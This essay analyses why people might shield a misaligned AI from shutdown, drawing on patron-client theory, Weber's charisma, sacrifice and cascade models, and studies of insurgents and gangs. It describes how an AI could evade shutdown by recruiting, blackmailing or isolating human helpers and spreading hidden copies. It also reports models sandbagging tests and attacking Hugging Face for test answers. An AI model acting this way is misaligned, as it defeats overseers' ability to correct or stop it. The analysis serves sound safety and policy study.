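# Human defenders of misaligned AI: what loyalty to charismatic leaders, insurgent patrons and spymasters suggests about shutdown

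## Why switching off an AI could depend on human loyalty

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. An early version of one leading chatbot was misaligned by the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment from February 2026, because it occasionally produced threats that nobody had intended, including a message to a user about blackmail and hacking. A future system that concealed its actions, or resisted shutdown to keep pursuing a goal, would be misaligned in the same sense and far more dangerous.

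An AI can become misaligned when its training goal is a poor substitute for what people wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading human evaluators, but not at giving correct answers. An AI can also learn the wrong lesson from training. Researchers taught an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The first experiment is more relevant to human loyalty, because some people will believe a system that training has made persuasive.

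Shutdown means stopping every running copy of an AI system on the order of its developer or a government. People own the buildings that house the system, hold the passwords and give the orders, and some of them may not want it to stop. A human defender is someone who acts to keep an AI running against the wishes of those entitled to stop it, whether by lawful protest or by breaking rules.

### What shutdown requires

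A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. Shutting it down therefore requires both stopping the machines that run it now and preventing anyone from starting it again from another copy.

A developer can stop an AI quickly when it owns all the machines the AI runs on. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of models on the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the control system itself goes down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) likewise says that shutting down AI confined to data centres is relatively straightforward technically.

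Shutting down an AI becomes much harder once copies have spread to personal computers or to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Barnett and colleagues think tracking down the copies could then be impossible in practice, and they are unsure whether such a system could be shut down at all. The last resorts they list are cutting off parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and deploying pervasive cyber weapons. These measures would also give many people with no fondness for AI a reason to oppose the shutdown order.

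A person can obstruct shutdown at several points, and the weights are probably the most important. An engineer who takes a copy home before the order arrives can undo a shutdown that succeeded everywhere else, provided that somebody supplies the computers to run it. An AI may be unable to rent those computers itself. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing, and Barnett and colleagues propose strong checks of this sort, including proof that a customer is human, to keep a rogue AI from spreading. A willing person can get past both the existing and the proposed checks by signing the rental contract. Staff who already run the computers can obstruct shutdown even more quietly by leaving some machines on and recording them as off.

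Shutting down an AI also requires someone to give the order and someone to obey it. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company learns that its most capable model is misaligned and decides on its own to shut it down. A government order would involve more people. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), published by Lieu's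 office.

The company's executives and engineers would then have to comply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, defiance would bring penalties of up to $20 million a day, and the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a qualifying model. By that description, the bill would not cover a private person with a stolen copy. The German broadcaster DW observed that even a successful act would rely on profit-driven private companies to cooperate.

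People with no access to the machines can still obstruct a shutdown order. Customers can ask a court to suspend it, voters can remove the officials who gave it, and protesters can make it politically harder to enforce.

### How the idea of human helpers developed

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities are coordinating to overthrow humanity, and asks whether people could simply unplug the servers.

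Karnofsky calculated, as an illustration, that the computing power used to create such a system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The figures came from a forecasting model, on the assumption that such AI would arrive around 2036. Training the system would take 10^30 computing operations and running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second, so the computation used for training would be enough for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time.

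A population of that size would still be vulnerable, because most of it would run on a few concentrated groups of servers that people could attack or switch off. The AIs would need property where they could operate safely, and human allies could rent the servers and acquire the land for them. Cold Takes lists several ways to recruit these allies: manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and genuine promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Since the base would officially be human property, the authorities could find it very hard to detect. In a smaller-scale version, a single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a handful of people and starts earning money. From outside, the operation looks like a small finance firm renting computers. Karnofsky called all this speculative, and the essay doesn't estimate how many people would accept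 such an offer.

The helpers in that account are mostly bought, frightened or fooled. The next year, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* described a person who acts from conviction, building an AI to destroy humanity out of rage, hatred or psychosis. Bengio also warned that AI systems might learn from interacting with people how best to influence their emotions and beliefs, which would let a system with no robotic body do great harm.

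The UK government's October 2023 *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* mentions several reasons someone might direct an AI to reduce human control, including the belief that highly advanced AI systems are "natural successors to humanity". A footnote gives as examples the computer scientist Richard Sutton's talk *AI Succession* and effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of rapid technological progress. The phrase "AI sympathizers", sometimes attached to this passage, comes from Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, a news report that paraphrased it. Holding this belief does not mean that someone would sabotage a shutdown. The UK government also stated that the paper did not represent its policy.

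Gizmodo called such scenarios highly unlikely given the technology of the day and cited the linguist Emily Bender, who regards them as a distraction from present harms. According to a companion paper from the UK Government Office for Science, reported by The Journal (2023), many experts saw few plausible routes to an existential threat. The AI would have to outpace countermeasures, gain control over critical systems and avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown looks easier if people are willing to help, because they could hide or restart a system that could not protect itself.

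More recent work emphasizes emotional attachment more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI systems could gain public support by taking on human traits and cultivating emotional attachment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that as people grow more attached to AI systems, some may try to remove restrictions on those systems for ethical reasons. It remains highly uncertain how common such motives are and whether people who have them could act on them effectively.

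Willing helpers thus differ in what they are loyal to. Some share the AI's goal and would back any system that promised to reach it. Others care about the AI itself, as a friend, partner or mentor, and would support it whatever it was trying to do. Proof that the AI had lied about its goal should shake the first group's loyalty but might have little effect on the second's.

### Five kinds of defender

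There are five kinds of human defender, including people who are paid, pressured or misled. The examples are illustrations, and only the first draws on a real person.

- The attached defend an AI because of what it means to them. The UK government quotes a user of a companion chatbot who was "happily retired from human relationships". An order to end such a service would take away this person's closest company.
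- The paid or dependent defend an AI because they live off it. A trader earns a good income from strategies that an AI supplies, and in return rents servers for it in the trader's own name.
- The recruited insider has authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets and uses it on the AI's behalf. A data-centre technician, whom the AI has threatened with the release of private messages, reports a group of machines as switched off and leaves them running.
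- The person who objects on principle believes the shutdown is wrong. A lawyer who thinks the system may have interests of its own asks a court to block the order.
- The deceived person does not know what the AI is doing. A manager sees accounts in which every server is earning money for the company, and argues against shutdown, while the AI systems are using those servers as a base.

Dependence can extend well beyond people on a payroll. The UK government expected the cost of maintaining or restoring human control to rise as economic production came to rely on AI systems. A hospital or bank that could not operate without a model might resist an order to stop it, even if it had no view of the model's character.

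The kinds overlap, and one person may move from one to another. A deceived user can become attached, learn the truth and stay. The trader may know that the income comes from an AI but not what the rented servers are for. The distinctions are still useful because the authorities need to respond to each kind differently. For example, a deceived manager needs information, and a blackmailed technician may need protection from the blackmailer.

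### Lawful defence and disputed diagnoses

Most defence of an AI is lawful speech, such as the petitions and public complaints of users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's model GPT-4o, or a citizen's letter to a legislator opposing a shutdown bill. Treating people who speak up in these ways as accomplices would be unjust. Some will object to the power being used, without any particular feeling for the AI or any wish to protect a dangerous system. Barnett and colleagues, who favour building the capacity for a halt, acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI development. Those measures include tracking the location of key researchers and monitoring researchers' computers.

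When the order comes, people may also be unsure whether the AI is misaligned at all. According to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, an article on Lieu's website, the events that could trigger an order under the Kill Switch Act include conduct that leads to at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, attempts by an AI to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown orders, and loss of control. Investigators can count deaths and estimate damage, though they may argue about the cause. Concealment is harder to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result may therefore be misleading, and experts may need to interpret a suspicious one in ways that outsiders cannot check.

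Even an open attack could leave room for doubt. In an exercise run by the research organisation RAND, participants acting as senior US national security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, identifies a key need to establish who or what was behind the attack. Cold Takes similarly suggests that if an AI had already secured its own base, people could see it gathering resources and behaving badly but still be unsure of the full scale of the threat. Some defenders would then be acting in good faith on a reasonable reading of the evidence. In some cases they would be right, and the authorities would be about to switch off a harmless system that people rely on.

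### Why the evidence must come from comparison

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so there are no cases of people knowingly defending an AI during one. The nearest events were far less serious. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, as reported in Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. The attack weakens the old objection that rogue behaviour happens only in fiction. But anyone who took the models' side afterwards was excusing a break-in, which is little evidence of what the same person would do with many lives at stake.

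Simulations and opinion surveys can fill only part of the gap. The players in RAND's exercise played the government's side. Survey respondents lose nothing by saying they would obey or defy a shutdown order, whereas a real defender might lose an income, a companion or their liberty.

People have often risked that much for other people. Villagers have hidden insurgents who paid or protected them, followers have stayed with a charismatic leader through a siege, and officials have passed secrets to a foreign handler for years. These cases fairly closely resemble those of the dependent, the attached and the recruited insider. They are also useful because many of the alliances eventually broke, and researchers could ask why. They match the objector on principle and the deceived person less closely, although both appear in every sizeable movement.

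The comparison is also limited by the differences between an AI and a human patron. A gang leader lives in one place, where police can arrest him, and can attend to only so many followers. An AI could talk separately with all of its defenders at once and continue from a copy after the original was gone. It might also one day stop depending on people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that the value of human cooperation would then fall to zero. Findings about what followers fear, need and believe are therefore more likely to apply to an AI than findings that depend on a leader's capture or death.

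## Theories of why people stay loyal to a patron or leader

Followers may stay loyal because they need what a patron provides, because they believe in a leader, because they have given up too much to leave, or because everyone else seems to be staying. Social scientists have developed a theory around each reason. One person can have all four reasons at once, but the theories suggest different ways of ending the loyalty. For example, a villager who needs a warlord's protection may leave when the police offer to provide it, while a disciple who believes in a leader may not want an alternative.

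### Protection and income

Anthropologists did most of the early work on patron-client relationships, in which a weaker party gives a powerful one loyalty and service in return for help. The political scientist James C. Scott applied their model to politics in *Patron-Client Politics and Political Change in Southeast Asia* (1972), arguing that clients trade loyalty for protection and subsistence. For example, a poor farmer might support a landlord who lends rice after a bad harvest, and repay the debt with labour or a vote.

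The exchange between patron and client is unequal, but clients can still regard it as fair, and how legitimate they consider the patron depends partly on what they get for what they give. In lowland Southeast Asia, these bonds tended to break down under colonial rule as farming became more commercial, class differences grew and the colonial administration expanded. Peasants who had once seen the relationship as collaborative came to see it as mere bargaining or exploitation. A patron can therefore lose clients by taking more than they think is fair, or because someone else offers them a better living.

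By this reasoning, an AI would keep its paid helpers as long as it paid them well and nobody else offered as much. The trader who rents servers for an AI would stay while the AI's strategies made money. If the AI began to demand riskier favours for the same return, the trader might feel exploited and look for a way to leave.

This may overstate the hold any one AI has over its clients. A farmer might have only one landlord within reach, but a trader can probably buy similar strategies from a rival AI company. Dependence on AI in general would then create no loyalty to the particular system the authorities want to shut down. The objection is weaker if the AI is far ahead of its rivals, or if the trader has already broken the law on its behalf. Switching to a rival could replace the trader's income, but the first AI might still hold evidence of the crime.

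### Belief in exceptional gifts

People may accept authority because they believe in the legality of its rules, the sanctity of tradition, or the exceptional qualities of a particular person. The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, called authority of the last kind charismatic, taking "charisma", or gift of grace, from early Christian vocabulary.

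Weber defines charisma only by how followers see the leader, so a leader with no real gifts can still be charismatic. His examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a sophisticated swindler. Followers recognise the leader because of some sign or proof, originally always a miracle, and then regard obedience as a duty.

Weber thought that charismatic leaders had to keep proving themselves, and that they would probably lose their authority if they were unsuccessful for long, above all if their followers did not benefit. In China, any misfortune, including drought, flood or defeat in war, counted against the emperor and could force him to do public penance or even abdicate.

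Pay has little to do with loyalty to a charismatic leader. In Weber's pure case, the leader's staff have no salaries, ranks or careers, and live on gifts or booty. Weber thought a chief whose staff stayed purely for material reasons was in a relatively unstable position. An AI that only paid its helpers should therefore be less able to rely on them than one whose helpers believed in it.

Morgan Shipley, who studies new religious movements at Michigan State University, applied Weber's idea to chatbots in *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader* (The Conversation, September 2026). Shipley accepts that AI has no charisma in the conventional human sense, but argues that users can form something like a charismatic relationship with it. A chatbot answers almost instantly, addresses the user directly, adapts to the user's circumstances and recalls earlier requests. Over time, the user may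 come to see it as a uniquely perceptive guide.

A religious leader's followers typically recognise the leader's authority as a group. In Shipley's account, an AI becomes charismatic to one person at a time, without a congregation or creed, even though millions of people may use the same system. One example is GitaGPT, which uses AI avatars of the god Krishna to offer guidance drawn from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. The potential following is large. Shipley cites a Pew Research Center finding that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. Shipley acknowledges that most users do not consider the experience religious.

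If Weber was right, these users would stay loyal while they kept seeing proof of the AI's gifts and leave after a long run of bad advice. But some advice can't be proved wrong, such as a chatbot's answer about what someone's suffering means or whether an experience was spiritually significant. An AI that stuck to such questions might never fail in its followers' eyes. Evidence that it had harmed strangers might not count as failure either, since Weber thought that the benefit to followers mattered most. Weber also didn't specify how long a leader must fail before followers leave, which makes the theory hard to test.

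Some readers of Weber would deny that an AI can be charismatic, because his definition refers to a quality of "an individual personality". Barisione, in *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, agrees that Weber thought of pure charisma as originally personal, but finds a less personal conception in much of *Economy and Society*, the work that contains the definition. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charismatic authority comes more from followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism. On that reading, an AI could be charismatic simply because people treated it as charismatic. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda told Anis (2026), in *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening*, that AI may help with information and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality". That may well be true, but it wouldn't rule out charisma, because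 Weber allowed for charismatic swindlers, who can't transmit spirituality either.

A better objection to Shipley's comparison is that giving advice is different from giving orders. Weber defined authority as the probability that people will obey a command, and excluded influence that comes only from erotic attraction or from skill in sport or discussion. A chatbot that people find wise and consoling may have only this sort of influence. They might take its advice about a divorce and still refuse to hide a copy of the chatbot from the police.

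### Sacrifice and services

Religious groups often forbid ordinary pleasures and ask members to give up time, money or opportunities. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) argued that rational people could benefit from joining such a group. He treated religion as a club good, which members produce together and enjoy more when others take part. Some people want the benefits without doing the work, and in Raynold's (2014) summary of the theory, these free riders make the religious experience worse for committed members.

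In *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (2008), the economist Eli Berman and the political scientist David Laitin use a simple model to explain how demanding sacrifice keeps free riders out of a group. In the model, some people can earn high wages outside the group and others cannot, but the group can't tell them apart. High earners would contribute less as members because they lose more by giving up working time. The group therefore demands a sacrifice that benefits nobody directly, such as years of religious study, and sets it just high enough that joining is no longer worthwhile for high earners. People with poor prospects elsewhere still join, because membership in a committed group is worth more to them than the time they lose.

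Prohibitions such as dietary laws and Sabbath rules make it harder to socialise or spend money outside the group, so members devote more of their time to it. Hostility from outsiders can have the same effect, and Berman and Laitin point out that a group may benefit from provoking it.

They also apply the model to armed groups, including the Taliban and Hamas. In one example, a member of the group guards each checkpoint on a trade route. Loyal guards share the value of a convoy equally. A guard who robs the convoy keeps all of it but loses access to the group's services.

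Suppose ten guards protect a convoy worth 100, and each could earn 20 elsewhere. A loyal guard gets a tenth of the convoy's value, or 10, while a thief gets all of it plus the outside wage, or 120. A guard will therefore stay loyal only if the group's services and the satisfaction of doing his duty are together worth more than 110 to him. If he could earn 40 elsewhere, they would have to be worth more than 130. This implies that a group with better clinics, schools or insurance can trust its members with more valuable convoys or more ambitious attacks. Berman and Laitin tested this prediction with data from the Middle East. The group's hold should be weaker where governments and markets already provide these services well.

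An AI could find reliable defenders in similar ways, by reserving its best help for people who had given up a job or a friendship for its sake and by recruiting people with few other prospects. According to the club model, these defenders would be the hardest to win away from the AI. Public ridicule could make them more loyal by making the outside world less welcoming.

However, a religious club has to screen its members because they provide its services. An AI can provide services by itself, so a lazy chatbot user does no harm to other users. An AI would therefore have little reason to demand sacrifices, except from people it trusted with secrets or important tasks. The threat of exclusion is also weak if the AI always takes people back. Berman and Laitin note in a footnote that members may be more likely to defect if they expect the group to forgive them later, and a commercial chatbot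 will usually serve a returning customer.

Sacrifice may create loyalty rather than reveal it. Berman and Laitin concede that years in a seminary may have ruined Taliban recruits' job prospects, rather than shown that those prospects were already poor. Either way, better opportunities outside the group would make it easier for members to leave.

The model assumes that one traitor can ruin the whole operation. This is true of a convoy or a bomb plot, but an AI with copies hidden by many separate helpers could survive even if most of them were unreliable. If ten people hide a single server together and each independently has a 90% chance of staying loyal, the chance that nobody betrays it is only about 35%. If each of the ten instead hides a separate copy of the AI and knows nothing about the others, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65%, even if each person has just a 10%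 chance of staying loyal.

### A simple condition for staying

A formula can combine the benefits of staying, the ties that members would lose and the attractions of life outside. The one below is only an illustration. None of these theorists proposed it, and the numbers are arbitrary. A follower stays if

pV + T − (1 − p)L > O

Here p is the follower's estimate of the probability that the patron survives, and V is the value of future benefits if the patron survives. T is the value of the ties the follower would lose by leaving, L is the penalty for having stayed with a patron that loses, and O is the value of life outside.

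Rearranging the formula shows how likely the patron's survival must seem for the follower to stay:

p > (O − T + L) / (V + L)

If V = 100, T = 20, L = 50 and O = 40, the right-hand side is 70/150, or about 0.47. The follower will stay if the patron seems to have a 50% chance of surviving, but not if the chance seems to be 40%. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | The follower stays if p exceeds |
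|---|---|
| No change | 0.47 |
| Life outside improves (O rises to 60) | 0.60 |
| The follower has no ties to lose (T falls to 0) | 0.60 |
| The penalty for having stayed doubles (L rises to 100) | 0.60 |
| There is no penalty for having stayed (L falls to 0) | 0.20 |
| Leavers are punished as hard as stayers (O falls to −10) | 0.13 |

A higher threshold means the follower needs less persuasion to leave. A job offer, new friends outside the group and a heavier penalty for staying all raise the threshold to 0.60 in this example. Punishing people who have already left is counterproductive, because a follower who expects the same punishment either way will stay even if the patron seems to have only a one-in-seven chance.

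An amnesty for everyone would also make followers less likely to leave. It would remove the penalty for staying and lower the threshold to 0.20, because followers could wait at no risk to see who won. Leniency works in this model only if leaving early is better for followers than staying until the end.

The formula needs changing when the patron is an AI. It assumes that loyal followers keep their ties even if the patron loses, which makes sense if those ties are with other followers, but someone attached to the AI itself would lose the relationship at shutdown. If T counts only when the AI survives, the threshold in the original example rises to about 0.53, so this person should be slightly more willing to leave an AI that seems likely to be shut down. Real people might instead stay with a companion because it had little time left.

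Followers may also be able to affect the patron's chances. A technician with the last copy of an AI's weights might stay because they know that leaving could end the AI. The formula also doesn't describe Weber's disciples very well, since someone who regards obedience as a duty may not stop obeying when the odds change.

### Hidden doubts and sudden desertion

People judge a patron's chances partly by what other followers do, but those followers may be hiding their opinions. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition seems weak. If a minor event then makes the opposition seem slightly larger, a government that appears unshakeable could lose its support.

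Kuran's 1991 article *Now out of Never* used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. East Europeans had hidden their hostility to their governments, and so misled one another and themselves about whether an uprising could succeed. Governments that people privately despised seemed invincible. Once enough people lost their fear, open opposition could grow very quickly. Kuran told the writer Yascha Mounk that people dislike hiding their preferences and are worse off for doing it.

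People also differ in how many others must take part before they will act. *COU 4*, a University of Rochester teaching page on mass uprisings, explains that joining a handful of protesters can get a person killed, whereas joining thousands carries little personal risk. Bold people will join a protest of about a dozen, while cautious people wait until they are sure thousands will take part.

Imagine that ten people are helping to hide an AI. The first will leave even if nobody else does. The second will leave after seeing one departure, the third after seeing two, and so on, with the tenth leaving after seeing nine. Each departure sets off the next until all ten have gone.

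Now suppose the second person will leave only after two departures instead of one. The first person leaves and nobody follows. A survey would find almost no difference between the two groups, yet one collapses completely and the other loses a single member. The authorities could set off a collapse in the second group by persuading any one of the remaining nine to leave. Two departures would then be enough to move the next person, and the others would follow.

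Followers respond only to departures they can see. If the original ten can't see one another, the first person leaves and the other nine stay. If they can see only some of the others, the result depends on who sees whom. For example, if the first five people share one chat group and the last five share another, everyone in the first group leaves and everyone in the second stays. If the groups instead separate the odd-numbered people from the even-numbered ones, only the first person leaves.

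An AI that talked to each of its helpers separately could take advantage of this. It could keep them from learning about one another's doubts and assure each that the rest were loyal. Its helpers might also tell it doubts they would never tell another person, which would show it whom to reassure first.

Kuran's theory suggests that support for an AI patron could look solid until just before it collapsed, provided that followers could see one another. The same process could also help the AI. People may hide their attachment to a chatbot because they expect ridicule, so a shutdown order might bring out many more defenders than officials expected, as each public protest made the next less embarrassing.

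A sudden mass desertion seems unlikely among ordinary chatbot users, because they have little reason to hide their doubts. A subscriber can close an account without anyone noticing, so most who stay probably want to. Shipley's solitary followers would also have few fellow believers to watch. Kuran's theory seems a much better fit for people who work together to hide an AI, since they could have good reason to fear one another.

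Even then, nobody would know the followers' thresholds in advance. *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us* (2012) notes that such theories are well suited to simulation, but argues that important things were lost between the early theoretical work and popular accounts of the Arab Spring as a "Facebook Revolution". The example of the ten helpers has the same weakness, because a small change in one invented number reverses the result. It also assumes that seeing someone leave can only encourage others to go, when real followers might decide that the person was a traitor and become more determined to stay.

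## Field studies of communities that shielded insurgents and gangs

An armed group that hides among civilians depends on their silence, because some of them usually know who its members are. Civilians may keep quiet for reasons that look the same to a police officer questioning them: they are grateful for past help, they still need the group's services, they fear what it does to informers, or they dislike the authorities more than the group.

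Residents' motives for protecting a group should respond differently to change, though. Someone who depends on the group can talk to the authorities once another provider offers the same services, and someone who fears it can talk once it is too weak to take revenge. Gratitude may outlast the services and the threat. Hostility to the authorities should grow when soldiers or police hurt people.

### Buying information in Iraq

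*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) treats insurgency as a struggle over information. American and Iraqi forces could usually defeat insurgents they could find, but they often didn't know where to look, and local people did. In 2006 a Shia sheikh told Sunni colleagues on the Tal Afar city council that the fighters "don't pop up from the ground" and that some of those present knew who they were.

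In the model, the government chooses how much to spend on services and military effort, while the rebels choose how much violence to attempt. The community sees the results and decides whether to inform, which it can do anonymously. If the government wins control, people gain its services but live under a side they may dislike. If the rebels win, people suffer from the fighting around them. The community therefore informs if

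g + v > n

Here g is the value of government services, v is the harm that rebel attacks on the government do to local people, and n is how strongly the community prefers rebel rule. Suppose that g = 3, v = 2 and n = 4, in arbitrary units. The community informs because g + v = 5, which is greater than n. The rebels can restore its silence by attacking less, so that v falls to 1 or below, and the government can then get the community to inform again by improving services.

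Services have this effect only if people would lose them under the rebels. A clinic that would stay open no matter who is in charge gives people no reason to inform. Many officials seem to have understood this. In a survey of 210 people with authority over such projects in Afghanistan, 61% said they would halt a project if local support for anti-government groups increased.

To test the model, Berman and colleagues compared Iraq's 104 districts over ten half-year periods from 2004 to 2008. They used military records of 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces and data on about $3.1 billion of local reconstruction spending. Most of the money came from a programme that let American commanders pay for small projects in the areas they patrolled.

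Berman and colleagues found that violence fell within a district as spending there rose. From 2007 onwards, each extra dollar per resident predicted 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 residents over six months, a modest but not trivial reduction given the average of 58.6 attacks for the whole period. Districts with more spending still had more violence overall, because commanders spent most in places that were already dangerous.

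In the commanders' programme, projects costing up to $50,000 reduced violence roughly five to seven times as much per dollar as larger ones. Reconstruction projects outside the programme, which used about 90% of the money, had no such effect. The commanders' programme itself had no clear effect until 2007, when American troops began moving out of large bases and into small outposts among the population. Berman and colleagues think that soldiers who knew an area well were better at choosing projects its residents wanted.

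The troop reinforcements of 2007 could also explain the fall in violence, but the result was much the same when Berman and colleagues left out Baghdad, where most of the extra troops went. A more serious problem is that they had no data on tips. They accept that they cannot rule out that the projects instead reduced attacks by soothing grievances or winning over local leaders. Job creation seems a less likely explanation, since districts with more unemployment had less violence.

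Some of the recorded attacks may have had nothing to do with the insurgency. In 2006 a battalion in central Baghdad paid for rubbish collection, and attackers soon hit the trucks. The battalion commander found that the owner of a rival rubbish firm had sent the attackers.

Evidence from Afghanistan is less encouraging about aid. Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020), in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, randomly assigned vocational training and cash among 2,597 at-risk young people in Kandahar. Training improved their livelihoods only modestly and had little effect on which side they supported, and cash failed to raise their incomes. *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* also describes reconstruction in Afghanistan as ineffective. Random assignment makes the Kandahar trial stronger evidence than the Iraqi comparison in one respect. But the trial tested aid to individuals,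 which may give a whole village little reason to inform on insurgents.

If the Iraqi model is right, a community might give up a hidden AI in return for something it wanted and would otherwise lose. The whole community would not have to agree, because Berman and colleagues point out that a single informer can be enough.

### Whose violence Afghan villagers blamed

One common view of civil war is that civilians side with whoever controls their area. A tribal elder in Kandahar expressed this view by saying people "have no choices". If the view is right, civilians would care little which side hurt them, except as a sign of who is stronger.

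Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, tested this in 204 villages in the heart of the Taliban insurgency. Asking villagers directly whether they supported the Taliban could have endangered them and the interviewers, so the researchers used an endorsement experiment, which measures support for a group by asking about a policy that the group has backed.

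In one question, interviewers described a plan to reform Afghanistan's prisons. They told some villagers only that it was a recent proposal, others that it came from the Taliban, and others that it came from foreign forces. Everyone rated the plan on a five-point scale. Because each villager heard a randomly chosen version, any systematic difference in the ratings should reflect opinions of the endorser. For example, if the plain proposal averaged 3.5 and the Taliban version averaged 3.8, the extra 0.3 would suggest sympathy for the Taliban.

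An average of three other people were present at each interview, but each villager heard only one version, so nobody listening could tell from one answer which side the villager supported. The researchers needed policies that both sides had actually endorsed, and found four, including direct elections for district councils and a stronger anti-corruption office.

The survey reached 2,754 men in January and February 2011, according to Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), the working-paper version of the study. About 37% said that foreign forces had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33% said that the Taliban had. Harm included injury and property damage.

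Men who reported harm by foreign forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not increase support for foreign forces and reduced support for the Taliban only slightly. The researchers attribute the difference to intergroup bias, the tendency to judge one's own group more kindly. Most of the villagers were ethnic Pashtuns, like the Taliban, so they might excuse Taliban violence as forced by circumstances but see foreign violence as proof of bad character.

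Hostility to the foreign forces seems the best explanation for why those forces' victims became more favourable to the Taliban. Fear of the Taliban, gratitude and dependence explain this less easily, though fear could explain why the Taliban's own victims didn't turn to the foreign forces. Lyall and colleagues found only modest support for explanations based on economic aid or on who controlled the territory.

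Villagers may also have blamed the foreigners for some of the Taliban's violence. The foreign forces' own records attributed 89% of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban, yet slightly more villagers reported harm by foreign forces than by the Taliban. Property damage, which those records didn't cover systematically, could explain part of the gap. Some people may also have thought that the Taliban wouldn't have planted bombs there if the foreigners had stayed away.

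The survey could not establish cause as firmly as a randomised trial, because the harm was not randomly assigned. Foreign troops may have fought hardest near villages that already favoured the Taliban. The sample also excluded women, and approving of a Taliban prison policy does not mean a man would hide a fighter. Even indirect questions can't remove fear completely. In Now Zad, a district where foreign forces were attacking the Taliban during the survey, many men refused to answer the endorsement questions.

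A separate survey experiment in 100 villages measured something closer to the decision to inform. In *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing*, Lyall, Shiraito and Imai asked about a campaign to recruit local informants and found that people's attitudes depended partly on ethnic loyalty.

Compensation seemed to soften the effect of harm. Foreign forces typically paid about $2,500 to a family they had injured, while the Taliban might give a funeral oration and provide small monthly payments or kerosene. The finding about foreign payments is weak because few victims received them.

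These results are the best evidence here that heavy-handed enforcement can strengthen a patron. If police searching for copies of an AI wrecked the computers of people who had no copies, some of those people might start to sympathise with the AI. The effect would probably be greatest where residents already saw the police as outsiders. The Taliban's other advantage was that the villagers were forgiving fellow Pashtuns. It's much less clear that people would be as forgiving towards a machine that had hurt them.

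### Why Medellín's gangs governed more

Almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood of Medellín, Colombia, has a gang that sells drugs. Many of the gangs also stop fights, punish thieves, settle quarrels and collect debts. For *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. Only 46% of respondents agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without its gang.

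Some gang leaders said they governed out of a sense of duty or a desire for authority and respect. Several said governing also helped protect their drug sales. Quiet streets gave the police less reason to visit, and when officers did come, contented residents would warn the gang or hide its members. "The neighbors love us, do not rat us out to the cops," one member said.

Economists would normally expect a gang to retreat as the city provides more policing, just as a shop might cut back when a competitor opens next door. Blattman and colleagues added drug income to a standard model of competition and got this result:

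change in gang rule for each unit of extra state rule = (λπ − γ) / (2β − δπ)

Here π is the value of the gang's drug trade and other benefits of controlling the block, γ is the strength of competition from state services, and β measures how quickly the price of protection falls as the gang supplies more of it. The parameter λ measures how much more useful governing becomes as a way to protect the drug trade when the state comes closer, and δ shows whether each further unit of gang rule gives more or less protection than the last.

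Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0. If π is 2, the result is −0.15, so the gang governs less as the state governs more. If π is 10, the result is +0.25, so the gang governs more. A gang with a valuable drug corner has a reason to keep its neighbours orderly and friendly when the police are getting closer.

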